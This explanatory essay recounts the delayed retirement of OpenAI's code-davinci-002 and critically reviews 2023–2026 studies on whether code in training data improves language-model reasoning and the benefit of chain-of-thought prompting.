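code-davinci-002 outlived its announced shutdown by more than a year. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's public list of retired models, has two entries for it. The first gives the original date of 23 March 2023 for all four Codex models. The second gives 4 January 2024, and code-davinci-002 is the only one of the four in it. The model was certainly still running in between, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June 2023, ten weeks after the first date. If researchers kept their access until the second date, the "limited period" lasted a little over nine months.

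The second entry was part of a wider set of retirements that OpenAI announced on 6 July 2023. OpenAI was retiring its older completion models, which continue a piece of text, and planned to concentrate on chat. It had no plans to release new models publicly through the older interface, beyond the replacements it had just named. In March, a forum member had suspected that OpenAI wanted to phase out text completion altogether to put more guardrails around its models. The July announcement supported the prediction but did not necessarily confirm the suspected motive.

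OpenAI recommended replacing davinci with another base model, davinci-002, but recommended replacing code-davinci-002 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had tuned to follow instructions. Researchers therefore faced the same problem as in March.

Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, kept code-davinci-002 available longest. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, it closed the model to new deployments on 6 July 2023 but let customers keep existing ones until 14 June 2024. *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* later confirmed that the group of models that included code-davinci-002 was retired on schedule. Microsoft listed a maximum request of 8,001 tokens for code-davinci-002, which supports the higher of the two context lengths in OpenAI's documentation.

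The table gives the dates for code-davinci-002 and the later GPT-3.5 models. Apart from the Azure row, they come from OpenAI's list.

| Model | Service | Date of notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, first entry | OpenAI | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023, except for approved researchers |
| code-davinci-002, second entry | OpenAI | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
| code-davinci-002 | Azure | 6 July 2023 | 14 June 2024 |
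| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | OpenAI | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |

Kapoor and Narayanan had also worried about the chat models, because OpenAI was then offering to keep each fixed version for only three months. It ended up keeping gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the first fixed version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, for about 18 months.

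OpenAI carried out both of the 2026 shutdowns in the table. It shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and davinci-002 on 28 September, as the technology blog Digital Matters reported in *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). For the October date, Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had switched off a batch of old models, and named versions of GPT-4 and o1 but not gpt-3.5-turbo. The community tracker endoflife.date lists 23 October as GPT-3.5 Turbo's end date. By November, OpenAI had removed both GPT-3.5 models from its list of upcoming retirements.

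### Notice and researcher access today

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. It may withdraw preview models with much less notice, such as two weeks. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown.

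This is a clear improvement on 2023, but it might not have helped the users of code-davinci-002 much, because OpenAI called Codex a limited beta and the nearest category today is a preview model. OpenAI also does not always keep to the longer notice periods. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted the shortfall and that OpenAI had given no reason for it.

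The Researcher Access Program still exists, with clearer rules. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work for a non-profit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants should receive their grant within four to six weeks of the review. That answers some of the questions Kapoor and Narayanan raised about who qualifies and how long it takes. But the programme offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, which researchers can spend only on publicly available models, so it doesn't help those who need a retired one.

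### What happened to the weights

OpenAI has never released the weights of code-davinci-002, so nobody could download the model and run it themselves, as The Decoder pointed out when OpenAI announced the shutdown. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but these are much newer and cannot replace code-davinci-002. OpenAI does not state in its list of retired models whether it keeps copies of them, so outsiders don't know whether code-davinci-002 still exists.

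If researchers had the weights of code-davinci-002, they could rerun the published benchmarks and try new ones, but they would still have no matching model trained without code to compare it with.

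## Experiments on whether code training improves reasoning, 2023–2026

Researchers had to train their own models to find out what code contributes to reasoning, and several teams did so between 2023 and 2026. Most of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only one team tested whether code training changed how much a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting.

### How to isolate the effect of code

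To test whether code training causes better reasoning, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on code. This is hard to arrange because adding code means either training for longer or removing other data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used both approaches in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, calling the first additive and the second competitive.

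In the additive design, the amount of text stays fixed and the code comes on top. If code makes up a share m of the final mixture, the total is

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

Petty and colleagues used 132 billion tokens of text, so a 25% share of code meant adding 44 billion tokens, for a total of 176 billion. The model with code therefore trained on a third more tokens, which alone might have improved its results. To check this, they also trained text-only models on the larger token totals.

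In the competitive design, the model is trained on a fixed total of N tokens, of which mN are code and (1 − m)N are text. Training takes the same compute as for a text-only model, but the model with code is trained on less text. If it does worse on general knowledge, the cause may be the missing text rather than the code.

Either design can show whether code raises benchmark scores. Yao Fu and his co-authors had made a narrower claim, that code gave models the ability to reason in steps. Testing that takes four scores, because each model has to answer both directly and with written steps:

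D = (code model with steps − code model without) − (text model with steps − text model without)

If D is positive, code training made the written steps more useful. A code model could beat a text model on every benchmark and still have a D of zero.

### The first studies, 2023–2024

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared PanGu, a Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 100 GB of text, with a model of the same size that the researchers trained on similar text plus 50 GB of Python. The model trained with code scored 0.1 to 4.5 points higher on all four reasoning tests that did not involve programming. The largest gain, 4.5 points, was on a logic test where every score is a multiple of 1/22, so it probably amounted to one question.

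Petty and colleagues pointed out that, besides code, the two models differed in the amount of training data (about 42 billion tokens for the code model and about 26.5 billion for PanGu), the number of attention heads and the optimiser settings.

With reasoning steps in the prompt, the text model gained 22.8 points on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and the code model gained 24.2. On E-KAR, a test of analogies, the gains were 37.3 and 36.7. The code model's gain was therefore 1.4 points larger on ScienceQA and 0.6 points smaller on E-KAR, which is close to no effect. Ma and colleagues saw the results as more favourable to code training because the code model had the highest final scores. But they had put a ready-made explanation of each question into the prompt, so the models only had to use the reasoning, not produce it. The models were also far smaller than the roughly 100 billion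 parameters at which Wei and colleagues had found that writing out steps began to help.

Petty and colleagues had better controls but even smaller models, with 374 million parameters. They trained models on each mixture from five random starting points. More code helped the models translate English sentences into logical formulas and do multi-digit arithmetic. When the total amount of training data was fixed, arithmetic performance peaked at 40–50% code. More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, identifying the shared meaning of related words, and general knowledge. These losses also appeared when the amount of text stayed the same, so having less text can't fully explain them.

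The study also tested the models on BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding those about programming. With the total amount of training data fixed, code made scores on the multiple-choice tasks vary more and improved the tasks that gained most, but it had no significant effect on the average. The models answered without examples or written steps, so the study measured only benchmark accuracy.

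Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) reported the most favourable results in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, first released in August 2024. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0% to 100% of the data. The model with 25% code did best on reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model without code (a relative difference, which would turn a score of 50 into 51.7). Reasoning scores held steady up to 75% code, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one without any. World knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

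The order of training mattered too. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were mostly text. It beat a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text by 8.8% on reasoning, although it was trained on less than half as much text. They saw similar patterns at 2.8 billion parameters, but varied the share of code only at the smaller size. Their reasoning tests covered question answering, sentence completion and similar tasks, but not mathematics, and they did not compare answers with and without written steps.

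### Removing standalone code from a 10-trillion-token corpus

The main challenge to these findings came from *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Zhao, Fang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

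The "code" domain contained standalone functions and scripts, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations removed. The mixed domain, Code-NL, included notebooks and question-and-answer pages, where code snippets alternate with explanations, often of problems in mathematics, finance or science.

Zhao and colleagues trained one model on all the domains and another without the code domain, using the same number of tokens for both. In the second model, they increased the other six domains, including Code-NL, proportionally to replace the code. Both were mixture-of-experts models whose total size they don't give, but they repeated the comparison on ordinary models with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters.

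If the training settings in the paper are right, the models were trained on far fewer than 10 trillion tokens. Each run took 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so covering the 10-trillion-token corpus once would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens. At a more typical length of 4,096 tokens, a run would cover about 200 billion tokens.

Removing code from training badly damaged programming ability, as expected, but improved mathematics performance. The model trained with code scored 14.38% lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks. The difference was small on GSM8K (+0.4%), but the model with code scored 22.64% lower on the competition problems of MATH, 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench, and 71.53% lower on Minerva-Math.

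These percentages must be relative, because no model in the detailed results scores above 20% on Minerva-Math, so none could lose 71 percentage points. A relative loss of 14.38% would lower a score of 50 to about 43.

The table shows the percentage of problems each of the four smaller variants solved, first with code in the training data and then without it. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the last column is the paper's overall mathematics score.

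| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 7.0 | 20.1 / 25.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 45.1 / 46.6 |
| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 31.6 / 32.9 |
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 / 13.6 | 36.2 / 38.5 |

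Zhao and colleagues say that the same pattern holds across these models, and it does for MATH500 and for the overall score, which is 3–20% lower with code. But on OlympiadBench, the model with code did better in all four pairs, the opposite of the 47% loss in the main experiment. The table may also contain mistakes, because in four of the paper's five areas of ability, the overall scores for 16 and 32 experts are identical although the individual scores differ. The evidence that code hurts performance on the hardest mathematics is therefore weaker than the headline figures suggest.

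The competitive design also limits what the result means, because taking out code made room for more mathematics. If code had been 20% of the mixture, for example, the model without it would have been trained on a quarter more mathematics than the other one. That could explain its better scores even if code does no harm. Zhao and colleagues accept that they measured the effect of swapping one kind of data for another. This is what a developer with a fixed budget needs to know, but it doesn't show the effect of adding code to the same text, which may be closer to what OpenAI did.

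One result bears directly on the 2022 argument. The 5-billion-parameter model trained without standalone code solved 63.1% of GSM8K, exactly what code-davinci-002 had scored with written steps, so standalone code is evidently not necessary for that level of performance. The newer model had other advantages, though, including mixed code and prose and a mathematics domain that contained synthetic problems. Zhao and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether code changed the benefit of writing out steps.

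### Standalone code and code mixed with prose

To reconcile their results with the earlier ones, Zhao and colleagues argue that previous researchers defined code too broadly. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, included markup such as HTML and Markdown, which contains a lot of ordinary writing. On this view, the reasoning gains came from documents that combine code or mathematics with explanation, not from programs alone.

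Some of the results in *To Code, or Not To Code?* fit this account. Aryabumi and colleagues took a model trained only on code as a baseline and varied its training data. Replacing 15% of the code with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks raised reasoning scores by 6.3%, and replacing 20% with markup raised them by 2.8%. But a model trained almost entirely on code would probably benefit from any English. The biggest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% of the code with synthetic Python problems whose solutions were formally verified, so the quality of the code seems to matter as well.

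Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, which would have required removing Code-NL while keeping the standalone code. To test a related idea, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text and used it to select the most code-like of their mathematics documents, which tended to have indented, clearly separated steps. Replacing part of the mathematics data with these documents, without increasing the total, raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average. MATH improved by 23.17%, while GSM8K fell by 6.29%.

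This is good evidence that the kind of mathematics text matters, but weaker evidence about why. The selected documents were about five times as long as those in the MATH collection that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, and their derivations had more steps. The documents' layout may have helped, or they may have contained more mathematics worth learning from.

The distinction matters for code-davinci-002 because OpenAI's code data probably fell between the two categories. Chen and colleagues described no filter that removed comments from the 2021 Codex data, and Codex could hardly have learned to write functions from docstrings if its training files had contained none. OpenAI had no obvious reason to start removing comments for code-davinci-002.

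If the code domain that Zhao and colleagues removed contained no English comments, it was quite different from the data OpenAI had added, since a typical GitHub file mixes code with English explanation. Their finding would then be compatible with Codex-style data having improved reasoning. Petty and colleagues had left comments in their own code and suspected that pairing code with a description of what it does was an important part of the benefit, but they left that for others to test.

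### Which properties of code matter in fine-tuning

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the role of code comments by fine-tuning existing models rather than pretraining new ones. They assembled 120,000 coding instructions with answers in ten programming languages, and the same number of ordinary instructions. They altered the code in various ways and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, running 3,331 experiments in total.

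Models trained on versions of the data with moderately fewer tokens, including the version with no comments, often performed about as well as those trained on the original. Training on some versions with misleading content also caused little loss in performance. These results are evidence against the idea that the English in code files provides most of the benefit, at least at this stage of training.

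Changes to the structure of the code, such as deleting all the whitespace, generally hurt performance more than changes to names, keywords or comments, especially on mathematics and programming. Outside programming tasks, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code or better. Rewriting each program as a numbered list of steps in English usually worked worst.

That last result fits poorly with the idea that code teaches reasoning because a program solves a task one step at a time. The English list kept the steps and their order but lost most of the benefit. Pseudocode and flowcharts may show loops and branches more clearly than a list does. If so, the benefit comes from the explicit structure rather than the sequence of steps.

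Fine-tuning is a limited test here because the models had already been pretrained on code. Code made up 17% of the pretraining data for Llama 3, one of the model families Waheed and colleagues used, according to Aryabumi and colleagues. Fine-tuning such a model on more code shows the effect of the extra examples, but not how the model would have performed without any code training. Waheed and colleagues also measured benchmark scores, not the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

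Later fine-tuning studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on the code and the model. According to *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), fine-tuning on code from one range of complexity gave better reasoning scores than a mixture of all levels in 83% of experiments. But picking the best of several ranges after seeing the results favours the ranges over the single mixture. With four ranges and one mixture, one of the ranges would score highest 80% of the time by chance.

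Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, fine-tuned six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on a balanced set of 1,706 Python examples. Average accuracy on question answering rose for all six, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Accuracy on mathematics rose for only four, one of them by 0.1 points, and fell by 3 points for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers did not test for statistical significance or compare results with and without written steps.

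### Other mixtures and non-linguistic data

In pretraining, too, a change that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another meant to test the same ability. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. Mixtures that raised scores on one commonsense benchmark often lowered them on others. A researcher who used only one or two benchmarks could reach the wrong conclusion about commonsense reasoning in general.

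The study can't show how much of this was due to code. Every mixture contained at least 25% code, and as the share of code rose, so did the share of curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, while the share of web text fell. Fan and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers by their probability, so the models never wrote out any reasoning.

Their experiments also found that switching to web pages filtered for educational content raised accuracy on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by 5 points for a model with 240 million parameters, but lowered it by 4.4 points for one with 1 billion. Because the effect reversed between those sizes, it is risky to assume that findings about code at 374 million or even 5 billion parameters would hold for a model as large as code-davinci-002 probably was.

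Code may not be special among structured kinds of data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models briefly on data containing no words or programs. They started with a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small, randomly generated neural network repeatedly updated every cell according to its neighbours, and the language model learned to predict the resulting patterns. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the sequence itself, much as it must work out a task from examples in a prompt.

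After 164 million tokens of this, the models went through ordinary pretraining. The researchers tested reasoning on models with 1.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned for GSM8K and for BigBench-Lite, a smaller version of BIG-bench. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, the score with four attempts rose more, from 25.9% to 36.5%. When the first stage used ordinary web text instead, that score rose only to 29.7%. The improvement on HumanEval was not statistically significant.

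So data without explanations or worked solutions can improve reasoning scores a little, perhaps because it trains the model to track patterns over long stretches of input. Code might help partly for the same reason, which would fit Peter Liu's 2022 suggestion that code teaches models to use distant context. But Lee and colleagues compared the cellular automata with web text and sequences of nested brackets, not with code. They also measured only accuracy, so it remains unknown whether either kind of data makes a model better at using written steps.
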